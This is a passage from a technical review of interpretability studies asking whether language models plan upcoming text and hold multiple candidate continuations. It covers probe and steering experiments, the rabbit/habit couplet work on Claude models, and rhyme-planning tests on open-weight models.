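In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) openly accept the weaker standard, counting a model as planning if a decoder can recover information about coming text from its activations. They tested this at paragraph breaks in text written by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, again in two ways. The first copies the hidden states of all layers at the break into a nearly empty prompt and lets the model write. The second uses a linear map to turn the states into a vector that summarises the next paragraph, which a separate program then turns back into text.

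Each recovered paragraph was scored by how similar its meaning was to the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. The transplant scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. Text the model wrote from an empty prompt scored 0.20, and text it wrote after seeing the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. When the model generated the paragraph again from the whole preceding text, it still scored only 0.82, because sampling gives a slightly different paragraph each time.

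The scores for topic and detail are more informative about what the state holds:

| Source of the text | Same or related subject area | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 76% | 3% |
| Transplant | 43% | 15% |
| Rewriting with full context | 99% | 79% |
| Empty prompt | 4% | not given |

The hidden state at a paragraph break usually contains the subject of the next paragraph but seldom its specific content. Many different paragraphs could share a subject such as Mayan architecture. These results therefore suggest that the state narrows down the next paragraph, but they give little reason to think that it holds one particular paragraph, let alone two.

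Pochinkov and colleagues also looked at when the second paragraph's subject appears. In Gemma 2 9B, over 20 pairs of topics, text decoded from positions before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. The model seems to select the next subject when it reaches the break. These results show no sign that it holds the next paragraph in its hidden states while writing the current one, though a transplant can miss information that is present in a less accessible form.

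### Why five guesses are not five candidates

Suppose a probe on the story task gives "owl" a probability of 0.6 and "squirrel" 0.4. Because of how the probe was trained, these probabilities are not enough to conclude that the hidden state represents both animals, the owl more strongly.

Each story in the training data contains one animal, and training penalises the probe by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to that animal. Imagine 100 hidden states that the probe cannot tell apart, of which 60 led to owls and 40 to squirrels. If the probe gives "owl" a probability of q for all of them, its total penalty is

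−60 log q − 40 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.6. The probe has learned the right proportion for the group. Each state in the group may hold both animals. But it's equally possible that 60 of the states hold only "owl" and 40 only "squirrel", in a form that this probe can't read. Or every state may hold just the idea of a woodland animal, with the choice still to come. All three cases produce the same 0.6 and 0.4.

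Dong and colleagues always had the model write its most probable token, so the prompt fixes the whole response and the 0.4 can't describe any randomness in it. A perfect probe would put all its probability on the animal that appears, even if the hidden state also represented a strong runner-up, because the runner-up never appears in the probe's training data. The spread of a probe's probabilities can therefore suggest alternatives that the hidden state doesn't represent, or miss ones that it does.

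Using a more powerful probe partly helps, since any spread that disappears must have been due to the weaker probe's limitations. Dong and colleagues' probes stopped improving at fewer than 128 hidden units. That shows only that larger probes of the same kind did no better with the available data, so some of the remaining spread could still come from limits in the probe or its training data.

Decoders that produce text instead of probabilities can fail differently. If a hidden state could lead to a paragraph about either monster trucks or kidney disease, a linear map that minimises squared error will predict the average of the two summary vectors, and the text decoded from that average might be about neither. The logit lens avoids these effects because it isn't trained on outcomes, but its list of words may still reflect a single constraint that many words satisfy.

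### New York, Los Angeles and New Angeles

Even a perfect probe for each future position would leave out something important. Suppose that a model is equally likely to continue a text with "New York" or "Los Angeles", and that each name is two tokens long. A probe for the first position should give "New" and "Los" 0.5 each. A probe for the second should give "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each. These are marginal probabilities, meaning that each describes one position without regard to the other. Multiplying them gives the wrong picture of the whole name:

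| Name | Probability in the model | Product of the two probes |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Los Angeles | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.25 |
| Los York | 0 | 0.25 |

The joint probability of a two-token phrase is P(first) × P(second | first), but the probes supply P(second) instead of P(second | first). The mismatch gets worse with longer phrases. If there are k equally likely phrases of n tokens, and no two share a token at the same position, the separate predictions allow kⁿ combinations, only k of which are actual phrases from the set. With three phrases of four tokens, 78 of the 81 combinations mix tokens from different phrases.

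When linear probes recover "New", "Los", "York" and "Angeles" from a hidden state, they don't show whether the state pairs "New" with "York" and "Los" with "Angeles". The probes would give the same readings at each position if the model were about to write "New Angeles" or "Los York". The state must encode the correct pairings to hold two continuations rather than a collection of words.

The learned prompt in *Future Lens* comes closer, because it supplies the first token and so gives a conditional prediction. One could transplant the same state into two runs, supply a different first token in each, and see which token follows. The pairings should be arbitrary, because GPT-J has learned from its training that "York" often follows "New" and could predict it without the transplanted state. For example, the original passage could say that either Anna Petrov or Maria Lindt will get a job. If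 "Anna" then led to "Petrov" and "Maria" to "Lindt", the pairings must have come from the state. Even so, the state might hold them only as facts about the passage and not as two ways of continuing it. Pal and colleagues supplied only the tokens that GPT-J itself preferred, so their results don't cover the branch that the model did not take.

This problem had appeared some years earlier in machine translation. In 2018 Jiatao Gu and colleagues built a non-autoregressive translation system, which produces all the words of a sentence at once instead of one after another. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, but a system that chooses each word separately may produce "Danke Dank" or "Vielen schön". Gu's group called this the multimodality problem because the distribution of correct translations has several peaks, or modes, and independent choices can combine words from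 different ones.

The same issue arises in methods for making language models faster. Wu and colleagues mention Medusa, a 2024 system that adds extra output heads to a model's last hidden state. One head predicts the token after next, another the token after that, and so on. Each head predicts its token independently of the others, so the results are again marginal probabilities. Medusa takes several of the top guesses from each head and arranges the combinations as a tree. If two heads cover the two tokens of the city name and each supplies two guesses, the tree has four branches, including "New Angeles".

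The original model then checks all the branches in a single forward pass, with a mask that lets each branch attend only to its own earlier tokens. An outside program compares the results and keeps the longest branch that passes the check. This forward pass contains several continuations, but only as separate input tokens that the program wrote out. The tree is therefore no evidence that the hidden state behind the guesses held more than one continuation.

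Later systems such as EAGLE-3 (2025) draft one token at a time and feed each drafted token back into the drafting network. A branch that starts with "New" can then continue with "York", so fewer branches are discarded. This extra computation connects the two tokens, so good drafts don't show that the original hidden state contained the connection. Accurate heads are also harder to interpret if developers trained them together with the model, because joint training may teach the model to store more about later tokens than it otherwise would.

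### Probes that learn from many outcomes

If training on single outcomes makes the spread of a probe's predictions ambiguous, the natural remedy is to measure the distribution of the model's outcomes and train the probe on that. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to continue the same text many times.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, worked out how to do this for every token of a response. They took an answer by GPT-3.5 and went through it one token at a time. At each position they considered every token that had at least a 5% chance of appearing there, up to ten of them. They put each one in place, let the model complete the text 30 times, and recorded the final answers. If oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after token w at position t, the overall outcome distribution at that position is

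oₜ = Σ_w p(w | text before t) × oₜ,w.

The analysis took about a million tokens per response. It covered 30 questions in each of seven tasks and used a statistical test to find points where the distribution changed abruptly.

In one response, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. For the first 33 tokens, its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct answer. At token 34 it wrote "Mia", and from then on nearly all completions ended with Mia Sara. At least one such change occurred in 63% of responses when the model had to join the last letters of four names, 43% on a broad test of knowledge, 30% on multiple-choice algebra questions, 7% on short stories, and none on a simple task about coin flips.

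Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks at unexpected tokens may mean that models determine their final response as they write instead of planning it. Their method can't settle this because it uses only outputs. Before token 34, GPT-3.5 had a real chance of ending with either actress. Its hidden states might have held both names, or the model might have retrieved a name only when it needed one. The probability of each ending can be calculated whether or not any hidden state contains it, as with the last word of a couplet.

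In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) computed outcome distributions for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ten algebra questions, then trained linear probes to predict the whole distribution at a token from the hidden state at that token. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual distributions match. A prediction of 50% for each of two answers therefore scores well only if the model's completions split about evenly between them. This removes much of the ambiguity in probes trained on single outcomes.

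At layer 8 the error was 0.11, compared with 1.53 for giving every answer the same probability and 0.85 for always assigning all the probability to the most common answer. A control experiment tested how much of this accuracy came from the wording alone. It used probes trained on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, which read the same text. These probes predicted Llama's outcomes with an error of 0.19. Gemma has no access to Llama's internal workings, so whatever the probes found in its states must be available from the text itself.

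The comparison with Gemma is the most useful part of the study. Llama's own states give better predictions than Gemma's, and the gap widens in later layers, where Gemma's error rises. Zur and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama's states may carry information about its coming decisions that is not in the text. But Gemma's states alone achieve about nine-tenths of the improvement over the 0.85 baseline, so any competent reader of the text could work out most of what the probe predicts. Gemma is also the smaller model, and some of the remaining gap may come from its processing the algebra less well.

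The held-out data were also close to the training data, because Zur and colleagues held out token positions rather than whole questions. Outcome distributions often stay nearly constant over long stretches of a response, so a probe trained on token 80 can easily predict the distribution at token 81. A test on new questions would be harder, and ten questions is a small sample.

Zur and colleagues also tried to change the model's final answer by steering. One question gives a book's price at a 10% profit and asks for the percentage of profit or loss at another price. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model's response ended with a 3% loss. For each answer, they collected 500 responses that ended with it and 500 that did not, and used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a steering vector. Steering towards "3% profit" often worked until the model wrote the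 word "loss" at token 114, and almost never worked after that. Across four questions, the success of steering towards an answer had an average correlation of 0.64 with how likely that answer already was, both measured on logarithmic scales.

Steering therefore works best while the answer is still undecided. This is equally consistent with a hidden state that holds the answer as a possibility until the fork and with one that holds no answer yet, which would be easy to steer in any direction.

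Even a perfect prediction of the outcome distribution would not show that the state represents the answers separately. With two answers, "profit" and "loss", a softmax gives probabilities that depend only on the difference between their strengths, so the split is even whether both strengths are 2.0 or both are 0.1. A network that stores only a position on a single scale from loss to profit could produce the same split. A linear probe could predict the distribution equally well in all these cases, but the state holds two candidates only if it has a separate strength for each answer.

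Telling these cases apart would require changing "profit" alone and measuring the effect on "loss", as in the test for "rabbit" and "habit". The steering vectors that Zur and colleagues used can't do this, because each one pushes the model both towards one answer and away from the others.

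## Rabbit and habit: the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, weakened the representation of "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and measured the effect on "habit". Maar and colleagues call this work the first study of implicit planning in poetry generation. The results are good evidence that the model represented both words before it began the line, but much less informative about how it settled on one of them.

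### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt consisted of a request for a rhyming couplet, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. The model took the most probable token at each step and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning jointly favouring "rabbit" only when the last word was due. To check, they built an attribution graph backwards from "rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the output of every later feed-forward layer. But important parts of the graph were at the line break, before the second line had begun.

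In the graph, features active on the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features for words that would complete the rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". The word features are active at the line break. When the last word is due, they help activate another group of features that promotes saying "rabbit" and raises the word's logit. Other features in the full graph promote earlier sounds of a possible rhyme word, such as the "ab" that both candidates share with "grab it".

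So the graph contains features for the constraint, which activate features for the candidate words. The candidate features seem to be the same ones that are active whenever the model reads about rabbits or habits. Lindsey and colleagues found no evidence of a separate set reserved for planning.

A second graph, traced back from the word "like" in the middle of the line, contains the same "rabbit" features. They promote features for comparisons that end in a noun, which are typically active just before phrases such as "like a". If the graph is right, the "rabbit" features influenced the choice of words leading up to "rabbit", which is backward planning even by Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition.

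### Changing the words at the line break

Because the graphs describe a substitute network, the researchers then altered features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. To suppress a group of features, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, usually −10. This is a much stronger intervention than deleting the group, which would set it to zero.

They made these changes at the line break and measured the effect in two ways. In one test they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" and recorded only how the line ended. In the other, the model wrote the whole second line afresh, 500 times for each intervention. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give the most common endings:

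| Change at the line break | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word when the model rewrites the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22%, addict 3% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2%, "crab, it" 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, regret 2%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% | it 30%, then gift, bit, hit, lift and swift at 1% each |
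| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

In the best-known of these results, the probability of "habit" rose from 19% to 95%, even though "a starving habit" barely makes sense. "Rabbit" and "habit" shared practically all the probability to begin with, so once the probability of "rabbit" fell to nearly zero, "habit" had almost all of it, whether or not the two words interact inside the network.

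Suppressing "habit" along with "rabbit", instead of "rabbit" alone, removes "habit" from the listed endings in both tests. Since changing the "habit" features at the line break was enough to remove the word, the model was probably not just using the rhyme sound to find "habit" again at the last moment.

The "green" results show how much the model adapts a line to its ending. When the line already contained "like a starving", "green" fit poorly, and the model sometimes put a noun before it to make it fit, as in "gremlin green". The three listed endings with "green" total 41%. When the model could write the whole line, 73% of lines ended in "green", even though the researchers injected it at a third of the strength. One of these lines was "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".

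Suppressing the rhyme features cut both "rabbit" and "habit" to less than a tenth of their normal activation, as expected from the graph. The new whole-line endings "blabber" and "grabber" lack the "it" sound but keep the "ab", presumably because the separate features for that sound were still active. "Rabbit" and "habit" may therefore have become candidates because they satisfied both sound constraints.

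In another test, the researchers kept only "His hunger was" and suppressed "rabbit" at the line break. The model then wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", so the sentence changed three words before the rhyme.

### Other positions and other poems

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the intervention at each token of the prompt in turn. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green" and recorded the probability of "green" as the last word. The intervention worked only at the line break, the only position where the planned-word features were active.

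Injecting "green" right before the last word had no effect, probably because the injected feature represents the word, unlike features that push the model to say it. The feature came from the line break of another poem and is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Later layers and positions would have to use this representation to activate the features that make the model say "green", and an injection at the last token may come too late for that.

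This position test used a single poem, and the effect may not be universal. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, could not reproduce the line break's role in four much smaller open models.

For a broader check, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the first line was "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and the original second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it ended in "a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme scheme.

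One of the successes the paper lists for "rabbit" ends in "hare" ("Soft and slow like a timid hare"). This suggests that the features represent the animal as well as the word. A "candidate" at the line break may therefore be somewhat broader than one exact token, but still much narrower than a rhyme family.

The 70% figure shows that a word at the line break can control the ending in many different poems. The experimenters supplied the word each time, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model puts one word there by itself, let alone two.

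### How much the graphs could miss

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't establish how often the model plans. The researchers also don't report how many of the poems had two or more candidates. They present their cases as examples of what can happen and say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

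The substitute network is also an imperfect copy. A similar network for the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied matched the original on only half of the test prompts, though these were fairly hard prompts, on which the model had predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The interventions on the real model partly address this problem. They confirm that the line-break features affect the ending, but not that every step in between works as drawn.

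Attention is a larger gap for the question of comparison, because the graphs take the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The model correctly answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows the letter "b", but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. They investigated further and found features that are active on the correct option and apparently work by changing where the model attends.

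Similarly, if the model assessed "rabbit" and "habit" in the couplet and then used the result to direct attention, the graph could show "rabbit" reaching the last word but omit the assessment. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since developed a way to explain attention patterns by the features that produce them and to add this to the graphs. Such a graph would be useful for the carrot couplet.

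Inhibition is also hard to see because the graphs include only active features by default, which leaves out any feature that another has switched off. Lindsey and colleagues did find inhibition elsewhere in the same model by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. Features for familiar names suppressed features for being unable to answer. The carrot couplet had no matching prompt for such a comparison.

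### "Habit" at 98%

The paper reports that the features for "habit" stayed at 98% of their normal activation after the researchers suppressed "rabbit", both in the last-word test and when the model rewrote the whole line.

This reading is the study's best evidence that the model held two separate candidates. If the model had held only the rhyme sound, "habit" should have fallen along with "rabbit", as both words did when the researchers suppressed the rhyme features.

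It also counts against strong inhibition between the words at the line break. In the invented example with inhibition, removing "rabbit" tripled the strength of "habit". Pushing "rabbit" below zero could have raised "habit" further. No feature group rose above 106% of its baseline in the "His hunger was" test either. Lindsey and colleagues report no inhibitory link between "rabbit" and "habit" in either direction.

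Taken at face value, the readings suggest that the candidates are active together at the line break and compete somewhere later, but there are several reasons for caution.

The first is the method of intervention, which the researchers call constrained patching. They choose a layer, and up to that layer a change to one feature can affect others only directly. Indirect effects, in which "rabbit" acts on a third feature that acts on "habit", can appear only in later layers. Direct effects in the earlier layers are guaranteed to match the graph. If the "habit" features lie in those layers, the 98% partly repeats the substitute network's prediction, and the method would have blocked any indirect inhibition. The researchers put more weight on changes in the model's output than on readings of this kind.

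The strength of the suppression is also a problem. "Rabbit" and "habit" share most of their sounds, so their directions in the hidden state may overlap. If so, subtracting a large amount of the "rabbit" direction would also lower the measured value for "habit", which could cancel a real rise. Testing a series of smaller amounts would help separate the two effects, but the published tests of "rabbit" use only one strength. They also never suppress "habit" alone, so it isn't known whether "rabbit" would then stay at its usual level.

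Setting a feature to −10 times its value also shows only that the model's output is sensitive to that feature, not how much the feature contributed at its normal strength. For "rabbit", the graph helps because it traces a positive contribution from the normal activation to the output. The paper has no corresponding graph for a line that ends in "habit".

Finally, the readings cover only the word features at the line break, so inhibition could still take place at the last word, among the features that promote saying particular words. The researchers did notice a late feature there that becomes active just before "rabbit" and lowers its probability, but nothing connects this feature to "habit". They found similar features for other words, including "Austin" in a question about Texas, and suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence.

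### How one ending takes over

In the whole-line results, removing "rabbit" made "habit" less common, from 34% to 26%, which doesn't fit simple competition between the two words. With 500 samples in each condition, this fall is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably not chance. If the lines that would have ended in "rabbit" had been spread proportionally among the other endings, "habit" and "it" would both have risen to about 43%, close to the 44% that "it" reached.

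One possible explanation is that "rabbit" normally supports "habit" a little. Lindsey and colleagues write that the candidate completions have positive edges to the features for saying "rabbit", and if that includes "habit", the two words reinforce each other, perhaps through their shared sounds. Another is that the intervention disrupted more than its target. Endings outside the four most common words made up 7% of lines before the change and 26% after it, so the steering spread the model's choices more widely as well as removing one of them. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but neither seems to involve "rabbit" inhibiting "habit".

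Lindsey and colleagues call "rabbit" the model's preferred plan, and it is the ending the model reaches by always taking the most probable next token. Over 500 sampled baseline lines, however, "habit" and "it" were equally common and both more common than "rabbit", so the model had not clearly settled on "rabbit" at the line break. The ending "it", in lines such as "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it", remained at 30% with both planned words suppressed, so it hardly depended on either.

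At the line break, the odds of "rabbit" against "habit" were 22 to 34. By the time the model had written "His hunger was like a starving", with only the last word left, they had risen to 81 to 19, an increase by a factor of more than six. Much of the selection must therefore have happened while the model was writing the line.

This suggests how two co-active words could produce one coherent line without the network comparing the lines they would make. Each word raises the probability of phrases that lead to it. "Rabbit" favours "like", and "habit" may favour "a powerful". After "His hunger was", those openings compete in the softmax for the next token, and the sampling rule picks one. From then on the text itself favours the matching ending, because "starving" can describe a rabbit but not a habit.

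Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this account, and it may be wrong. It matters because their results can sometimes seem to show more than they do. Backward planning could in principle come from output competition spread over several words, even though it seems to require a decision at the line break.

### "Considering multiple possibilities"

In their introduction, Lindsey and colleagues write that the model shows signs of "considering multiple possibilities for what it will say well in advance". Elsewhere they describe it as holding several planned words "in mind" (their quotation marks) at once. In their discussion, they distinguish considering alternatives from merely predicting its own future output, and note that pushing the model towards one alternative changes what it writes.

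The evidence supports saying that the model considered both "rabbit" and "habit" for this couplet, if "considering" means that both words were active and each could affect the line. A model that had predicted only its most likely ending would have no obvious reason to represent "habit" as well. The experimental changes to both words also had the expected effects on the ending.

In everyday use, though, considering two possibilities involves weighing them, and the experiment didn't test whether the model did this. The researchers changed the strength of the words directly, but never varied how well one of them would suit the poem while holding its familiarity and associations fixed. "Rabbit" is obviously associated with "carrot", and this alone could make its features strong. The model may not have checked beforehand that a sensible line could end in "rabbit", even though it went on to write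 one.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" claims more specifically that the model uses both the rhyme and the meaning of the first line to determine its candidates. This is plausible and is a kind of filtering, since a word has to match on sound to become active. But "rabbit" and "habit" could each pass such a filter separately, and the paper doesn't identify a further step that compares them.

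### The same couplet on Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the analysis of the carrot example on Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes their method, which turns a hidden state into ordinary prose.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state h and writes a short description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average squared error

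‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A description therefore scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the state. The versions in the paper account for 60% to 80% of the variance in hidden states.

At the line break after "grab it", the description for Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentions rabbits and gives sample continuations, including "For that is the habit of a rabbit". Here, both words from the 2025 study appear in a single line, which ends in "rabbit". A reader who saw only "rabbit" and "habit" in a ranked list might have taken them for alternatives.

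The description is weak evidence about what the hidden state contains. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could supply the rhymes itself from a hint of carrots and grabbing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it may infer things the state doesn't encode, and its descriptions sometimes include demonstrably false details. They advise looking for recurring themes.

They therefore tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a steering direction, which they added to the hidden state at the line break:

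h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

Here α sets the size of the push relative to the state. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, appearing about equally often. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The even split may mean that one hidden state can carry two candidates, since a single vector at a single position led to two different endings. However, the edit also changed the topic to cheese, and a vector that carried only "mouse" might also produce "house" because the words rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the steering worked only about 50% of the time, and some outputs were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

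A cleaner test is to replace the hidden state with the reconstruction of the edited description. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse", provided that the autoencoder worked at the layer where the 2025 study had located the plan. The Haiku result confirms the 2025 finding with a method that doesn't depend on transcoder features. For Opus 4.6, the researchers suggest that the relevant information may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The line break may therefore matter less in the newer model, although the steering results show that it still has some influence.

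The soldier couplet experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is further evidence of planning in a newer model. But neither that experiment nor the one on Opus 4.6, which changed "rabbit" and "habit" together, measured one candidate's strength before and after removing the other. The 98% figure from Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore the only such measurement in Anthropic's work on these couplets.

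## Rhyme experiments on models with open weights

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a proprietary model, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the "rabbit" and "habit" experiment on it. Researchers have run related experiments on models whose weights anyone can download, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, already present at 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen report that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion. Most of the conflict comes from where the researchers intervened and how much they required before calling something planning. The choice of models can't fully explain it, because both groups tested Qwen-3 models.

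Nearly all of the rhyme experiments on models with open weights change the rhyme sound, which is a constraint on the word, so they reveal little about whether a model holds particular words as alternatives.

### Steering from one rhyme to another

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, with 105 first lines written for each. They computed their steering vectors from 85 of each family's lines and tested them on the other 20, with 1,000 couplets for each test. Each time, they steered a single token, either the line break or the last word of the first line (the cue word).

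Steering at the cue word changed the rhyme in every model. Except in the models that rhymed worst, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one. This result alone is weak evidence of planning. Steering usually worked best in the lower layers, where the hidden state at "fright" still mostly represents the word itself, so pushing it towards "-ing" is close to editing the prompt. That would also change the rhyme of a model that improvised its line and attended to the cue word only at the end.

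Maar and colleagues' regeneration metric is more informative. After the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They delete the first line and the last word, which leaves "And stood for years, enduring every", and have the model supply the next word. Without "brick" in the text, only the remaining words of the second line can make "trick" or another "-ick" word more likely. If the model supplies "-ick" words more often here than after lines from couplets with other rhymes, those remaining words were leading up to the rhyme.

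All 23 models scored above this chance level. Lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led up to theirs. This is good evidence that the rhyme influences words before the last one, but the influence need not start early, since a model could pass the test by writing "golden" just before "light". The poem's subject may also help a model pass. A first line ending in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line about darkness favours "night" or "light" without any plan. The steered couplets partly control for this because their first lines end in a different rhyme, but a steering vector averaged over many "-ight" lines may carry some of their usual subjects as well as the sound.

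Maar and colleagues also studied how information about the rhyme reaches the middle of the line in Gemma2 9B. They found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that read the cue word and the line break from every position in the second line. They then ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two endings for the line, such as "every trick" and "sun and rain".

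The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout, but what they copy affects the next word only at a few positions, usually late in the line. Feed-forward layers then turn the copied information into specific words. A network like this doesn't need to hold a set of rhyming words at the line break, as long as the rhyme sound stays available.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen began with a simpler task than poetry. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it needs some information about the noun that comes next. Qwen-3 14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a".

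In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and activate other features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that often got the article wrong. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could only affect the output directly. The "accountant" features therefore seem to promote "an" through the intermediate features, rather than because their direction resembles the direction for "an".

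This is probably the clearest example of a candidate in an open model. The network represents a specific word before writing it, and that representation helps choose the word that comes just before it. The example doesn't show how many candidates there are, because Hanna and Ameisen searched only for features that matched the expected noun. They would not have counted features for "auditor", or for "bookkeeper", which takes "a".

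When given the wrong article, even the most accurate models wrote the expected noun only 30% to 40% of the time. In the other cases they wrote something else, but they could have selected it after processing the article.

Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma3 27B. In one question, there were 7 keys, 4 were lost, and the model has to say how many are left. The answer begins "Now there", and the model normally continues with "are 3". Steering towards the answer "1" at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. Steering worked unusually well on this question, though, and on average it turned "3" into "1" only 9% of the time.

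### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines for couplets and had each Qwen-3 model complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page". The researchers then built attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model.

One couplet from the largest model reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". According to the graph, the rhyme has little influence on most of the second line. About halfway through that line, features that represent being near the end of a line of verse become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line and bring forward its rhyme features, which eventually promote "laid". Interventions supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the near-end-of-line features, models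 above the smallest size reached their rhyme more than two tokens early.

To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The middle of the second line also changed, more than it does when the model samples another version of the line.

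Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the steered line's new middle suited the new rhyme better than the original middle did. They removed the last word from both lines, kept steering towards the new rhyme, and had the model finish each line. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. Steering had changed the middle without making it lead to the new rhyme any better, so they conclude that these models plan forwards but hardly backwards.

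This test may miss some backward planning because the steering is still on when the model produces the last word. Strong steering towards a rhyme might produce it after almost any line, regardless of how well the line leads up to it. The regeneration metric avoids this by removing the rhyme from the text. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features also missed a fair number of them, which would weaken the steering.

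### Cue word or line break

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the planned word worked only at the line break. Ma and Rui looked for the same planning site in 14 open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They compared the information probes could read there with the information the models used.

Probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word better than probes one token later, and this advantage grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. It was also clear in the largest Qwen and Llama models. From the probe evidence alone, all of them would seem to have a plan at the line break.

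Patching gave a different answer. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ends in "fright" or "fear" and the second line opens with "and hoped that" in both cases. They patched one position at a time and counted how often the ending switched to the other rhyme. When they patched all layers at once, the results for the largest model in each family were:

| Model | Switched after patching the cue word | Switched after patching the line break |
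|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the 11 smaller models exceeded 7% at the line break. The big Qwen and Llama models thus have information about the rhyme at the line break but don't seem to use it. They return to the cue word instead.

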